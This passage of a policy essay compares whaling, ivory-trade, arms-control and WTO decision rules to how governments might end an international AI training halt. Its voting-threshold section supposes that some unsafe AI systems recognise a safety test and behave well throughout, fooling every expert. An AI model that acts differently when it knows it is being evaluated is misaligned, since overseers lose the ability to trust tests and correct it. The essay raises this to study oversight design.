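The whaling scientists were exposed to politics. Donovan and Hammond explain in *Scientific Committee Handbook* that each member government may send as many scientists as it likes. The committee still recommended the procedure unanimously, but when it reviewed permits for research whaling, it was rarely unanimous for or against them.

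The procedure and the permits raised different questions. The governments had already chosen the procedure's objectives, and every candidate rule went through the same trials. A scientist who distrusted a Japanese formula could enter a rival one and compare the scores. To review the permits, the committee had to judge, among other things, whether the research was essential and whether scientists could do it without killing whales. The scientists who proposed the research also took part in the review. In 2009 the Commission changed the process so that a small panel of invited experts made the first assessment. The proposers presented their work and answered questions, and then the panel deliberated without them.

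The committee also had rules for handling disagreement. It did not vote on scientific matters, because winning a vote does not show that a claim about whales is true. When members could not agree, their report set out each view, attributing it to some members, others or "yet others", and individuals could publish a dissent in a minority annex. The chair sat with the secretariat's head of science instead of a national delegation when presenting the report to the Commission. These arrangements let commissioners see whether the scientists agreed, but they could not stop a commissioner from quoting selectively, as Hammond found.

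Money affected who could take part. The Commission paid for some outside experts and had a research budget of £308,320 for 2009/10, but many scientists depended on their governments or employers. Hammond told The Independent that he had spent more than a third of his working time in the previous year on the committee. The people who know most about frontier AI models often work for the companies that sell them, so a panel without its own budget and computing power would have to rely on those companies for expertise and access.

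An AI panel asked "Is it safe to resume?" would probably split, much as the whaling committee did over permits. A narrower question might be whether a testing method finds at least 95% of seriously misaligned models. Companies and their critics could each submit a method, and an independent team could try each one on models with planted flaws. Governments would choose the 95% figure, as they chose the 54% for whales. They could also copy Cooke's idea and raise the training ceiling less when the test results are less certain.

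The whale simulations drew on a long record of catches and on established models of how animal populations grow, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system ten times larger than today's would behave. A panel could rank the testing methods reliably and still be unable to say how much risk remains after using the best one.

### Who could judge AI safety?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. These rules make the panel harder to pack than the whaling committee was. But its task is to synthesise existing research in a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that excludes military AI, and it has no right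 to inspect a company's models. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, so it might well reject a panel finding it doesn't like.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, leads the more than 100 experts who work on it, and some 30 countries and several international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the available safeguards, and describes where experts disagree. It makes no policy recommendations and does not certify individual models. Bengio also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so a government eager to resume development might object to him judging whether the statement's condition had been met.

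Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have technical staff who test frontier models, largely under voluntary agreements with the companies. They can examine some models before release, which neither of the international bodies can do. But each answers to its own government, and China would have little reason to accept an American institute's word that an American company was ready to resume. Neither institute can forbid a release on its own authority, but the American one is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports, so its findings could contribute to a binding decision by other officials.

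The European Union has gone furthest in linking expert panels to legal powers. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk, and the Commission can eventually restrict the model or order it off the European market. The alert does not bind the company, and the Commission has no power over training outside the EU.

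None of these bodies can currently issue a finding that the parties to an AI halt would have to accept. The parties could give one that power by treaty, much as the Security Council made the suspension of sanctions on Libya depend on a report from the Secretary-General. Most plausibly, an international panel with its own budget would choose the testing method, and inspectors from several countries, including the United States and China, would apply it together and publish any dissent. Their finding could automatically raise the ceiling for a small, well-tested step. Governments would almost certainly keep the decision on superintelligence for themselves, and they should then have to say whether they reject the panel's evidence or object to the technology on other grounds.

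## Certifying a list of conditions: the ivory sales

Unlike the whaling moratorium, the ban on ivory acquired a list of conditions for ending it, and trade resumed twice after officials had worked through the list. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) banned international trade in African elephant ivory in 1989 by placing the species in Appendix I, the treaty's strictest category. In 1997 its member governments moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II, which allows regulated trade. They also approved one experimental sale of ivory from government stores to Japan, provided that the parties met the conditions in Decision 10.1.

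### The nine conditions of Decision 10.1

The treaty's secretariat acted as the technical body. The treaty's Standing Committee, a smaller group of governments that acts between full conferences, made the decision. CITES's *Decision 10.1 Part A* (1999) contains the conditions and the secretariat's report on them.

| Condition | What it required before trade could resume | Position in February 1999 |
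|---|---|---|
| a | Remedies for the weaknesses in enforcement and control that a panel of experts had identified | Botswana failed; Namibia, Zimbabwe and Japan passed |
| b | Verification by the secretariat, in consultation with African members of the Standing Committee | Inspectors had visited all four countries |
| c | Agreement by the Standing Committee that all conditions were met | Given for Namibia and Zimbabwe |
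| d | Withdrawal of the exporters' formal reservations to the Appendix I listing | Complete |
| e | Commitment to international cooperation in law enforcement | Accepted |
| f | Mechanisms for spending the revenue on elephant conservation | Accepted |
| g | A mechanism to halt trade and return the elephants to Appendix I | Procedure agreed |
| h | Compliance with the exporters' other precautionary promises | Left until the sale itself |
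| i | Agreement on systems to monitor legal trade, illegal trade and poaching | Systems agreed, but the one for poaching was new |

Condition a was the easiest to inspect, because the panel had already listed each country's faults. Secretariat staff visited the four countries between 9 and 27 November 1998. In Namibia they found that every tusk was recorded on computer and that police watched the storerooms 24 hours a day. In Zimbabwe they checked a random sample of records against the ivory and interviewed a foot patrol about its pay and equipment. They passed Zimbabwe, although they thought the standard boots were only of average quality.

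Japan had to show that its dealers could not pass off illegal ivory as legal. One check compared the weight of the signature stamps a carver had made with the weight of the original tusk. If the stamps weighed more than 60% as much as the tusk, a computer flagged the case, since the carver might have added ivory from elsewhere. But the database covered only a voluntary certification scheme, and a law that would require every dealer to keep a ledger was not yet in force. The secretariat passed Japan anyway, because it judged that the officials could already control the trade.

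In Botswana, the inspectors could not verify the origin of any ivory that had entered the central store before 30 October 1996, because of problems with the country's records. Staff had destroyed the paper records after copying them into a database, and a mishap had then apparently erased several thousand of the entries. Botswana wrote in December that it had dealt with the faults, but the secretariat had not been able to check this.

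Some of the other conditions left more room for judgement. Condition e mentioned the Lusaka Agreement, an African treaty against wildlife crime, as an example of cooperation. Namibia and Zimbabwe were unlikely to join it, and Botswana was undecided. The secretariat accepted other evidence, such as talks on a regional enforcement protocol. Condition h was circular if read literally, because trade could not resume until the exporters had kept promises about how they would conduct it. The Standing Committee resolved this by reading the condition as covering measures during or after the sale.

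In February 1999 the committee accepted the secretariat's conclusions. It authorised Namibia to sell 13.8 tonnes and Zimbabwe 20 tonnes from 18 March, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. Botswana had to wait for another inspection. CITES's *Verification of Compliance with the Precautionary Undertakings for the Sale and Shipment* (1999) reports that inspectors found the records adequate on a second visit that month, but it does not explain how Botswana had made up for the lost entries. Field stations still had no instructions for the new forms, and the government had not published its certificate of ownership. Once Botswana had corrected both faults, the committee's chairman let it take part.

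The secretariat attended the auctions in April, recorded each bid, and checked the weight and number of tusks before customs officers sealed the crates. In July its staff found the seals intact in Japan. The sales raised about $5 million. The secretariat complained that the work had taken significant staff time and money, although there were only three sellers and one buyer. Inspecting AI laboratories in several countries would take far more time and money.

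### A brake that needed proof of cause

Condition g was meant to protect elephants if the experiment went wrong. Under CITES's *Operational Procedure Regarding Implementation of Paragraph g) of Decision 10.1, Part A* (1999), a country could report an important increase in poaching or illegal trade. The secretariat would check the report and look for a link to the legal sale. It would recommend that the Standing Committee halt the trade if it concluded that the increase was "owing to" the sale, or if a country broke the conditions.

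The British environment minister told Parliament that the committee could return the elephants to Appendix I "if there is evidence of increased poaching". The minister did not mention that the secretariat had to attribute the increase to the sale before it could recommend a halt on that ground. This was the hardest part, since poaching can also rise because of a war, a drought or growing wealth among buyers. The procedure required a precautionary approach but did not specify how much evidence of a link would be enough.

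The agreed monitoring system, Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), could not yet supply background rates of poaching. According to a footnote in the procedure, information would become more precise once it did. Condition i required the parties to agree on a system but did not require any data from before the sale. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, point out that the effect of the 1999 sale could not be measured without a baseline. The power to halt trade was also of limited use for a single shipment, because a later halt could not recall ivory that Japanese buyers already owned.

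### The second sale and the disputed baseline

The governments tried to correct this when they approved another sale in 2002, this time from Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. Trade could begin no earlier than May 2004, and only after the secretariat had verified the importing countries, MIKE had reported baseline data, and the Standing Committee had agreed that the exporters and importers had met all the conditions.

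In March 2004, Kenya and eight other African countries argued that the sellers had not enforced the required monitoring and registration systems or the necessary domestic laws, according to IISD (2004), an institute that reports on environmental negotiations. In October 2006, the committee approved Japan as a buyer but found the baseline incomplete, so the sale could not proceed (UN News' *UN-backed treaty suspends ivory exports due to deficient monitoring of poaching*).

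The committee accepted the baseline on 2 June 2007. The Species Survival Network, a network of campaign groups, had objected in *SC55 Doc 10.2 MIKE Baseline Information* that two agreed monitoring sites, in Malaysia and Cambodia, were missing, and that sites in Thailand and India seemed to have replaced them without the committee's approval. The objection was reasonable, since anyone who can substitute monitoring sites can influence the baseline. But even data from all the agreed sites might not have been good enough to reveal the effect of a sale.

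China's application to buy ivory exposed a similar gap. Hsiang and Sekar report that a technical team judged China's registration and licensing systems "demonstrably effective" in 2005, but the committee refused the application because China was a destination for illegal ivory. The application failed again in 2007, when the committee's members split six to six. The committee approved it in July 2008, after another inspection. The inspectors could confirm that the controls worked as described, but governments disagreed over whether such controls were enough in a country with a large black market.

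Zimbabwe had joined the sellers in 2007. At auctions in October and November 2008, China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45.

### Did the sale increase poaching?

Supporters expected legal ivory to take customers away from poachers. Hsiang and Sekar explain that it could also help poachers, by making ivory respectable to new customers and by giving smugglers cover. Chinese dealers, for example, sold carvings but kept the official identity cards, which they could then use for carvings made from smuggled tusks. Whether legal sales reduce or increase poaching depends on which of these effects are stronger.

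The two researchers measured poaching by the proportion of illegally killed elephants, or PIKE:

PIKE = illegally killed carcasses / all carcasses found

Counting only illegally killed elephants would make poaching seem to rise whenever rangers searched harder. Dividing that count by all carcasses found largely removes this problem if rangers are equally likely to find poached elephants and those that died in other ways. The study used 562 annual observations from 77 sites in 38 African and Asian countries between 2003 and 2013. It adjusted for lasting differences between sites, fitted one trend before 2008 and another afterwards, and measured the jump between them.

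The average PIKE was 0.34 before the sale, and the estimated jump in 2008 was 0.13. Multiplying the number of deaths from other causes by PIKE/(1 − PIKE) gives the number of illegal killings. Sites averaged 13.57 elephants found dead from other causes in 2007, which implies 13.57 × 0.34/0.66, or about 7.0 illegal killings per site. With 13.09 such deaths in 2008 and a PIKE of 0.47, the figure is about 11.6, an increase of about 66%. Hsiang and Sekar also estimated that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%, although ivory seizures depend partly on how hard customs officers look.

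The MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group (2016), which advises the treaty's two elephant monitoring programmes, rejected the study. In the group's own analysis, PIKE rose from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, with no jump in 2008. The group said the results differed because Hsiang and Sekar had given a site with a handful of carcasses as much weight as one with hundreds.

Suppose a small site finds three carcasses each year, and the number killed illegally rises from one to two. A large site finds 100 each year, with 50 killed illegally in both years. The simple average of the two PIKE values rises from 0.42 to 0.58, but the average weighted by carcasses rises only from 0.495 to 0.505. The weighted average comes closer to describing what happened to a typical elephant, while the simple average describes a typical site.

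Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, found that the jump was confined to the smaller sites. Seven large sites accounted for just over half of the illegally killed elephants in the data, while 24 sites averaged fewer than three carcasses a year. When the economists randomly reclassified illegal deaths as legal at the smallest sites in 2008, seven changes were enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. Rangers sometimes have to guess how an elephant died, so errors on that scale are plausible. The economists also found no marked change in the price of raw ivory in 2008, in Africa or in China.

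Ivory prices are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sale might raise the price by attracting customers and lower it by making smuggling cheaper. Poaching could then increase while the price stays the same. Hsiang and Sekar's revised paper reports a jump of 0.128 when sites are weighted by their average number of carcasses, almost the same as without weights. Do and colleagues used similar weights but found only a steady upward trend, so other choices, such as how to draw the trend before 2008, must also matter.

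The advisory group also offered explanations including cheaper shipping, investors' demand for precious goods and a moratorium on further sales. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, replied that shipping costs fell in 2009, a year too late, and that governments agreed to the moratorium in 2007, a year too early. Chinese purchases of gold, jewellery and diamonds showed no similar jump. These are good answers to the particular suggestions, but the sale affected the whole world market at once, so there was no unaffected market for comparison.

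The sale may well have increased poaching, but the evidence does not prove it. None of these analyses found the lasting fall in poaching that supporters had predicted. The secretariat had to find a cause before it could recommend a halt, and soon after the sale it would have had even weaker evidence. Using only the two years before the sale and the two years from 2008, Hsiang and Sekar estimated that PIKE rose by 0.148, with a standard error of 0.117. By that method, PIKE would have had to rise by about 0.23 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If other deaths had stayed the same, poaching would have had to reach more than two and a half times its previous level.

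Monthly figures might have helped by showing more precisely when poaching rose. Hsiang and Sekar asked for them several times, but CITES could not release them under its agreements with the elephant countries.

### Why the parties never agreed on a general mechanism

Delegates at the 2007 conference had hoped to avoid repeating these arguments for every sale, so they asked the Standing Committee to propose, by the 2013 conference, a decision-making mechanism for future ivory trade. In return, the four selling countries accepted a nine-year moratorium on new proposals to sell their ivory.

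Progress was slow from the start. CITES's *Decision-making mechanism for a process of trade in ivory* (2016), a proposal from Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, says that the committee agreed in 2008 to commission a study, but that the consultants did not begin until December 2011. In 2013 the conference extended the deadline to 2016 and provided for a working group. The group's background paper was due by January 2015 but was not ready until November.

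CITES's *Decision-making mechanism for authorizing ivory trade* (2016) shows that the delay came partly from disagreement among governments. Some wanted general conditions and others wanted detailed criteria. They also disagreed about who should judge whether a country had met them. Many wanted the full conference to control any trade, while others would have let the Standing Committee approve sales once the conference had adopted the rules. Under the second arrangement, a country could have sold ivory without winning another two-thirds vote of the whole membership.

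They were also divided over what the criteria should cover. The paper suggested considering poaching and illegal trade across whole regions and the world. The three southern African countries proposed requiring exporters to have a management plan, mark and register their ivory, take part in the monitoring programmes, and have a system for spending the proceeds on conservation and local communities. None of their criteria for exporters set a maximum level of poaching. The three countries could reasonably object to losing income because another government failed to protect its elephants. Kenya could just as reasonably object that perfect records in Namibia would not protect Kenyan elephants if legal sales increased demand for ivory.

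In September 2016 the issue came to three votes, each requiring a two-thirds majority. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 26 September 2016* (2016) gives the results:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the work on a mechanism (Benin and seven others) | 45 | 46 | 11 |
| Adopt the southern African mechanism | 21 | 76 | 13 |
| The Standing Committee's document on extending its mandate | 20 | 76 | 13 |

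The governments thus declined to abandon the task formally, finish it or continue it. Kenya, also speaking for 28 other African countries, said a mechanism would "send the wrong signal at the wrong time" while elephants were in critical decline. Swaziland claimed that more governments privately supported the southern proposal but feared losing donors' money.

Without a mechanism, ivory stayed off the market unless two-thirds of the voting governments agreed to a sale, so opponents of the trade had little reason to compromise. The southern countries had already accepted their side of the 2007 bargain and had little left to offer. They warned that without a mechanism they would treat the restriction on their ivory as if it did not exist.

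In 2025 Namibia was still seeking permission to trade its registered stocks of raw ivory, and it proposed deleting the special conditions on its elephants. Harris, Botchwey and colleagues (2025) report in *CITES CoP20 Highlights* that Botswana, Japan and China supported the proposal, while Senegal, the European Union, Kenya and many others opposed it. The proposal failed in a secret ballot, with 22 votes for, 81 against and 14 abstentions. Opponents argued that it would undo the work of ending the global ivory trade, and Namibia could not have met that objection by improving its storerooms.

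### What a checklist could do for AI

An AI agreement could let a country raise its training ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP after four steps: protecting its models from theft, admitting resident inspectors, reporting serious incidents and testing an emergency shutdown. Inspectors could check each item, much as the CITES secretariat checked tusks and ledgers. A country that failed a check would know what to fix and could ask for another visit, as Botswana did. The list would also make it harder for a rival to invent new objections.

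But a country could complete all four steps and still train a model that nobody could control. The inspectors' report would be correct, because nobody had asked them whether the four steps were enough. The ivory list covered in great detail whether the legal trade was clean, but the most serious dispute was about poachers and smugglers outside that trade, whom the sellers could not control. An AI list that covered only the laboratory asking to resume could similarly miss the effect on competitors, which might respond by cutting their own safety work.

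Governments would therefore have to decide separately whether the list is sufficient, and say what evidence would make them revise it. If they want to learn from a small first step, they should collect baseline data beforehand and ask statisticians how large a change could be detected within a year. If only a near-tripling of serious incidents could be detected, a year with no detectable increase would be poor support for a larger step.

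They should also avoid making the brake depend on proof of cause. A rise in serious incidents above an agreed level could suspend further increases in the ceiling while the technical body investigates. Some suspensions would be mistaken holds, because the incidents had another cause. Requiring proof first would avoid those mistakes, but the next, larger model might be finished before the cause was proven.

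## Voting rules and the errors they produce

When China applied to buy ivory in 2007, the CITES committee split six to six and the application failed. Under a rule that approved applications unless a majority objected, the same vote would have let China buy. A council that votes on ending an AI halt will sometimes split too, so whoever drafts its rules needs to settle both how many votes a proposal needs and whether members vote on ending the halt or continuing it.

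Two treaties show that the effect of a three-quarters rule depends on which proposal needs the votes. In the International Whaling Commission, changing the catch limits takes three quarters of the votes, so a little over a quarter of the governments can keep commercial whaling banned. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another state. The convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the visit, and can do so only if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. A little over a quarter of the members can therefore ensure that the inspection goes ahead.

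| Decision | Rule | Result of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Change whaling catch limits | Three quarters in favour | Limits stay as they are |
| Carry out a chemical weapons challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote against | Inspection goes ahead |
| Begin an inspection for a nuclear test | 30 of 51 in favour | No inspection |
| Continue that inspection after its first report | Continues unless a majority votes to stop | Inspection continues |
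| Adopt a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling | Adopted unless every member opposes it | Ruling adopted |
| Amend the MIRI draft | Consensus of the council | No amendment |

### Red lights and green lights

The figure of 30 out of 51 comes from the talks on banning all nuclear tests, which ended in 1996. According to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history by the disarmament research group Acronym, the United States wanted a "red light" rule, under which inspections would go ahead unless a majority of the council voted to stop them, because it feared that evidence would disappear while diplomats argued. China, Russia, Israel and others feared harassment and spying, so they wanted a "green light" rule, under which inspections would need approval from two thirds or three quarters of the council (34 or 39 votes). The chairman proposed a simple majority of 26. China said it could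 not sign on those terms, and the United States eventually accepted 30.

Once an inspection is under way, the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) switches to a rule that lets it continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. The inspectors report within 25 days, and the council then has 72 hours to vote. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a majority in favour. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the council vote to reject the recommendation. The state that requested the inspection and the state being inspected may speak but not vote.

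Nobody has tried these rules, because the treaty has never entered into force. The chemical weapons convention makes inspections hard to block, but in its early years governments accused one another of breaches without requesting a single challenge inspection, so the rule went unused.

Australia had suggested making the voting rule depend on the evidence. If the international monitoring network had picked up a suspicious event, inspectors would go in unless two thirds of the council objected. If the only evidence came from a country's own intelligence, two thirds would have to approve. The negotiators did not adopt this, but it would suit an AI agreement. A council could require fewer votes to raise the training ceiling when international inspectors have run the tests than when it has only the company's results.

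The test ban also contains a kind of resumption clause. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as mining. The treaty bans them, but a review conference may consider permitting them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and a second conference would then have to amend the treaty, again by consensus. Acronym considered this so unlikely that the possibility could not justify any research on such explosions. The clause let China sign without formally giving up the idea. A government offered an AI halt "until the parties agree by consensus" should ask whether the other parties understand those words the same way.

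Reverse consensus makes decisions the hardest to block, because they take effect unless every member opposes them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the WTO, a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling against it. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that in 1988 the European Economic Community conceded this might seem "illogical". The WTO uses reverse consensus for these rulings, so the losing government can no longer block one unless every other member, including the winner, also opposes it.

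The loser can still appeal, and the ruling does not take effect while the appeal is pending. The members appoint the appeal judges by ordinary consensus, and the United States has blocked appointments for so long that no judges are left. In November 2026 it rejected a proposal to start filling the vacancies, which 132 members were making for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objects that the judges had created obligations the members never agreed to. Whether or not that objection is valid, one government disabled an automatic procedure by refusing to staff it. If inspectors' findings are to take effect automatically under an AI agreement, no single party should be able to keep the inspectors' posts empty.

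### Nine experts who are each right 80% of the time

The cost of a high threshold is easier to see with numbers. Suppose nine experts vote on whether development is safe enough to resume. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If development is unsafe, each has a 20% chance of wrongly voting to resume, and the probability that exactly k of them do so is

C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ,

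where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of nine. Adding up the results for five to nine votes gives a 2.0% chance of a mistaken resumption under simple majority. If development is safe, each expert votes to resume with probability 0.8, and a majority does so 98% of the time.

| Votes needed to resume | Resumes if unsafe | Resumes if safe | Resumes if unsafe, with a shared flaw |
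|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 2.0% | 98% | 11.8% |
| 6 (two thirds) | 0.3% | 91% | 10.3% |
| 7 (over three quarters) | 0.03% | 74% | 10.0% |
| 9 (unanimity) | 0.00005% | 13% | 10.0% |
| 1 (reverse consensus) | 87% | Almost 100% | 88% |

The best threshold depends on how a government weighs the two mistakes. In the earlier example, the eager and cautious governments both put the chance that development is unsafe at 2%. The eager government considers a mistaken resumption 20 times as bad as a mistaken hold and does best with a simple majority, while the cautious one considers it 1,000 times as bad and does best with six votes out of nine. Requiring unanimity would be worse even for the cautious government, because it would keep the halt in place in 87% of the cases where development was safe while reducing the risk only very slightly more.

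The last column shows the results when the experts' mistakes are not independent. In this scenario, one unsafe system in ten recognises the test and behaves well throughout, so all nine experts vote to resume. No voting rule can then bring mistaken resumptions below 10% of unsafe cases. Moving from simple majority to unanimity prevents fewer than two mistaken resumptions per hundred unsafe cases, but still prevents 85 correct ones per hundred safe cases. The cautious government would do better to ignore the vote and keep the halt. If a mistaken hold counts as a loss of 1, the government's expected loss is at least 2.1 under any of these rules and 0.98 if it keeps the halt.

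Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nine experts who are each wrong a fifth of the time will all approve a safe system only 13% of the time, and the flawed test will lead them all to approve an unsafe one 10% of the time. A unanimous vote to resume therefore lowers the probability that development is unsafe only from 2% to about 1.5%. Adding a second test that misses different problems would help much more than raising the voting threshold.

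### Members who vote by interest

Real experts differ in skill, talk to one another before they vote, and may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But the model's most important omission is that some members will vote for what benefits them, whatever the evidence.

Suppose three of the nine members always vote to resume, perhaps because their countries' companies would profit. A simple majority then needs only two of the other six, and the chance of a mistaken resumption rises from 2.0% to 34%. With a threshold of seven votes, that chance is only 1.7%. Now suppose the three always vote to hold. A simple majority still resumes in 66% of safe cases, but a threshold of seven can never be met, so the halt never ends. A high threshold therefore protects well against members who would resume regardless of the evidence, but not against members who would hold regardless. Under unanimity, a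 single member who always votes to hold can block resumption indefinitely.

The WTO makes most of its decisions by consensus, which let India stop 126 members, 90 of them developing countries, from adding to its rules an agreement that would make foreign investment easier. Van den Bossche describes the supporters' frustration in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*. India objects to negotiations that some members never approved, and wants the organisation to deal with older development issues first. A government can defend these objections in public, but the supporters could not have met them by improving the agreement. A member of an AI council could hold up resumption in the same way over tariffs or access to chips.

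One partial remedy is to take the vote away from the states most involved, as both weapons treaties do for inspections. Another is to let the council decide by vote but encourage it to reach consensus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical weapons convention, can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, though according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* it has generally worked by consensus. A member that knows the others could outvote it has more reason to compromise than one with a veto. Neither remedy works in a council of two. If the United States could not vote on its own request to resume, China would decide alone.

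### The MIRI draft's council of two

The MIRI draft has such a council. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* adds that they may remain the only ones. The council needs consensus to change anything, including the treaty. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed limits.

If both governments judged safety correctly 80% of the time and independently, they would agree to resume in 4% of unsafe cases and 64% of safe ones, which is tolerable for a rule with two vetoes. But the draft allows the council to grow. With members of equal skill, a council of three would agree to resume in 51% of safe cases, and a council of five in 33%. These figures support Scher and colleagues' argument that limiting the number of parties who must agree keeps the agreement flexible. A country that joins the council to gain a say also makes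 it harder for everyone to end the halt.

The veto covers individual training runs and a senior appointment as well as policy. The draft treaty permits training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side's inspectors may refuse, and the draft does not limit their grounds. The council also appoints the technical body's Director-General, apparently by consensus, so either government could block appointments and leave the post vacant, as the United States has done with the WTO's appeal judges.

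When delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Suppose a new method makes a run of 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as one of 10²⁴ used to be, and the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 10²³. If either government withholds its approval, the ceiling goes back up after 30 days, even though the method still exists.

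Drafters could reverse this default, so that an emergency restriction stayed in force until both governments voted to lift it. Scher and colleagues want review because overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions, and an overcautious Director-General would then need only one government's support to keep a bad restriction in force. A reasonable compromise might be a six-month restriction that the Director-General could renew only with new evidence.

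More dangerously, the wording allows emergency "changes" without specifying that they must make the limits stricter. A Director-General who believed that an outsider was about to build a superintelligence could argue that inaction posed a security risk and raise the ceiling. Thirty days would be long enough to train a model under the higher ceiling. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, they complete about 10²⁵ operations in a month. The higher ceiling would then lapse, but the model would still exist. The emergency power should only allow the Director-General to tighten the limits.

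### Who gains from deadlock?

When the two governments disagree, the draft's rules leave things as they are, which may suit one of them much better than the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement.

Suppose both governments privately believe that the next increase in the ceiling is safe. China might still prefer deadlock if the United States would use the increase to pull further ahead. It would vote to resume only if it would gain more from better AI than it would lose by falling further behind, and no safety test affects either amount. The United States might likewise prefer deadlock if resuming would help China catch up. Countries may keep using their existing models during a halt, so a halt could preserve an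 American advantage that China would need larger training runs to overcome.

The government that wants to resume could offer the other a large enough share of the benefits, such as access to the new model, to make b exceed g. That may be the only way to get the other government's vote if better evidence would not change it. But such offers reward governments for pretending to have doubts, and a government that expects one will be slow to admit that it is satisfied.

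Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". This is convincing when only one government is under pressure. If an American president wanted to revive the stock market before an election by letting companies train larger models, China could refuse. The argument is less convincing when both governments are under pressure at once, because both might then be unwilling to use their vetoes. This could happen if companies in both countries were losing money, or if both governments feared the same outsider.

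Consensus makes the limits as hard to tighten as to loosen. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 10²³ after two to remain equally strict. The draft acknowledges that its research restrictions may not stop all such progress. A government that wants more capable AI can therefore veto each reduction in the ceiling and wait, without having to persuade its rival to relax anything.

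The rule would resist that pressure better if raising the ceiling required both governments' votes but lowering it required only one. Either government could then abuse the power by lowering the ceiling until its rival could train nothing useful. The parties could limit the abuse by agreeing in advance how far one government may lower the ceiling in a year. A limit of one third of the previous level would match the historical trend, and any larger cut would need both votes.

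## Arbitrators, neutral experts and courts

A government that loses a vote on the training ceiling, or suspects that its rival lowered the ceiling for commercial reasons, may want someone outside the council to judge the dispute. It could turn to a permanent court, arbitrators chosen for one case, or a neutral scientist. None of them can hear a dispute between states without those states' consent, which they usually gave years earlier in a treaty clause.

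The clause should also specify the standard of review, which is how closely the outsider re-examines someone else's judgment. Suppose inspectors report that a test catches at least 95% of seriously misaligned models, and the ceiling rises as a result. Judges could check only the procedure, for instance whether the inspectors ran every trial the parties had agreed on. They could also ask whether the evidence reasonably supports the 95% figure. Or they could set the report aside and decide for themselves whether the ceiling should rise. The WTO's judges have often faced this choice, because governments often defend trade barriers as safety measures.

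### Provisional bans and undue delay

Under the WTO's agreement on food and health measures, a government must normally base a health restriction on a scientific assessment of the risk. Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but it must then seek the information needed for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

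The agreement doesn't define a reasonable period. In a 1999 case about fruit imports, the WTO's appeal judges held that its length depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get. Japan had kept its restriction for about four years without a proper review, and the judges found this too long because the information would have been relatively easy to collect. By the same reasoning, an AI halt could lawfully last for decades if alignment turned out to be very hard, as long as the parties kept working on it.

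A government might also adopt a justified restriction and then refuse to do the research, a problem that Lang (2008) raises in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*. If the restriction becomes illegal, people lose protection against a danger that nobody has ruled out, but if it stays legal, the government benefits from remaining ignorant. In an AI halt, judges could avoid both results by ordering the government to fund the research or to let others do it.

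The biotech dispute was about regulators who would not decide. The European Union stopped approving genetically modified products in 1999 without announcing a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained, and the EU "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, according to the WTO (2006). A three-person panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003.

The panel found that the EU had breached the agreement by failing to complete its approval procedures "without undue delay", which affected 24 products, according to IISD. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* explains that the moratorium was not itself a health measure under the agreement. The panel did not rule on whether the products were safe. The EU had argued that the science was still developing, but the panel replied that this did not by itself justify putting off a decision, since regulators could refuse a product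 or approve it with conditions.

Judges can therefore stop a government from stalling without having to decide whether a technology is safe. If an AI council had 90 days to act on a favourable finding and failed to do so, a court could order it to vote and give reasons. The court could not make anyone vote yes, but a government that voted no would have to state an objection that others could examine.

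Six EU countries had also banned products that the EU had approved. They could not rely on Article 5.7 because the EU's scientific committees had already assessed those products, which showed that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment. An AI agreement could likewise prevent a government from calling the evidence insufficient after the agreed experts had found it sufficient, unless the government could point to something new.

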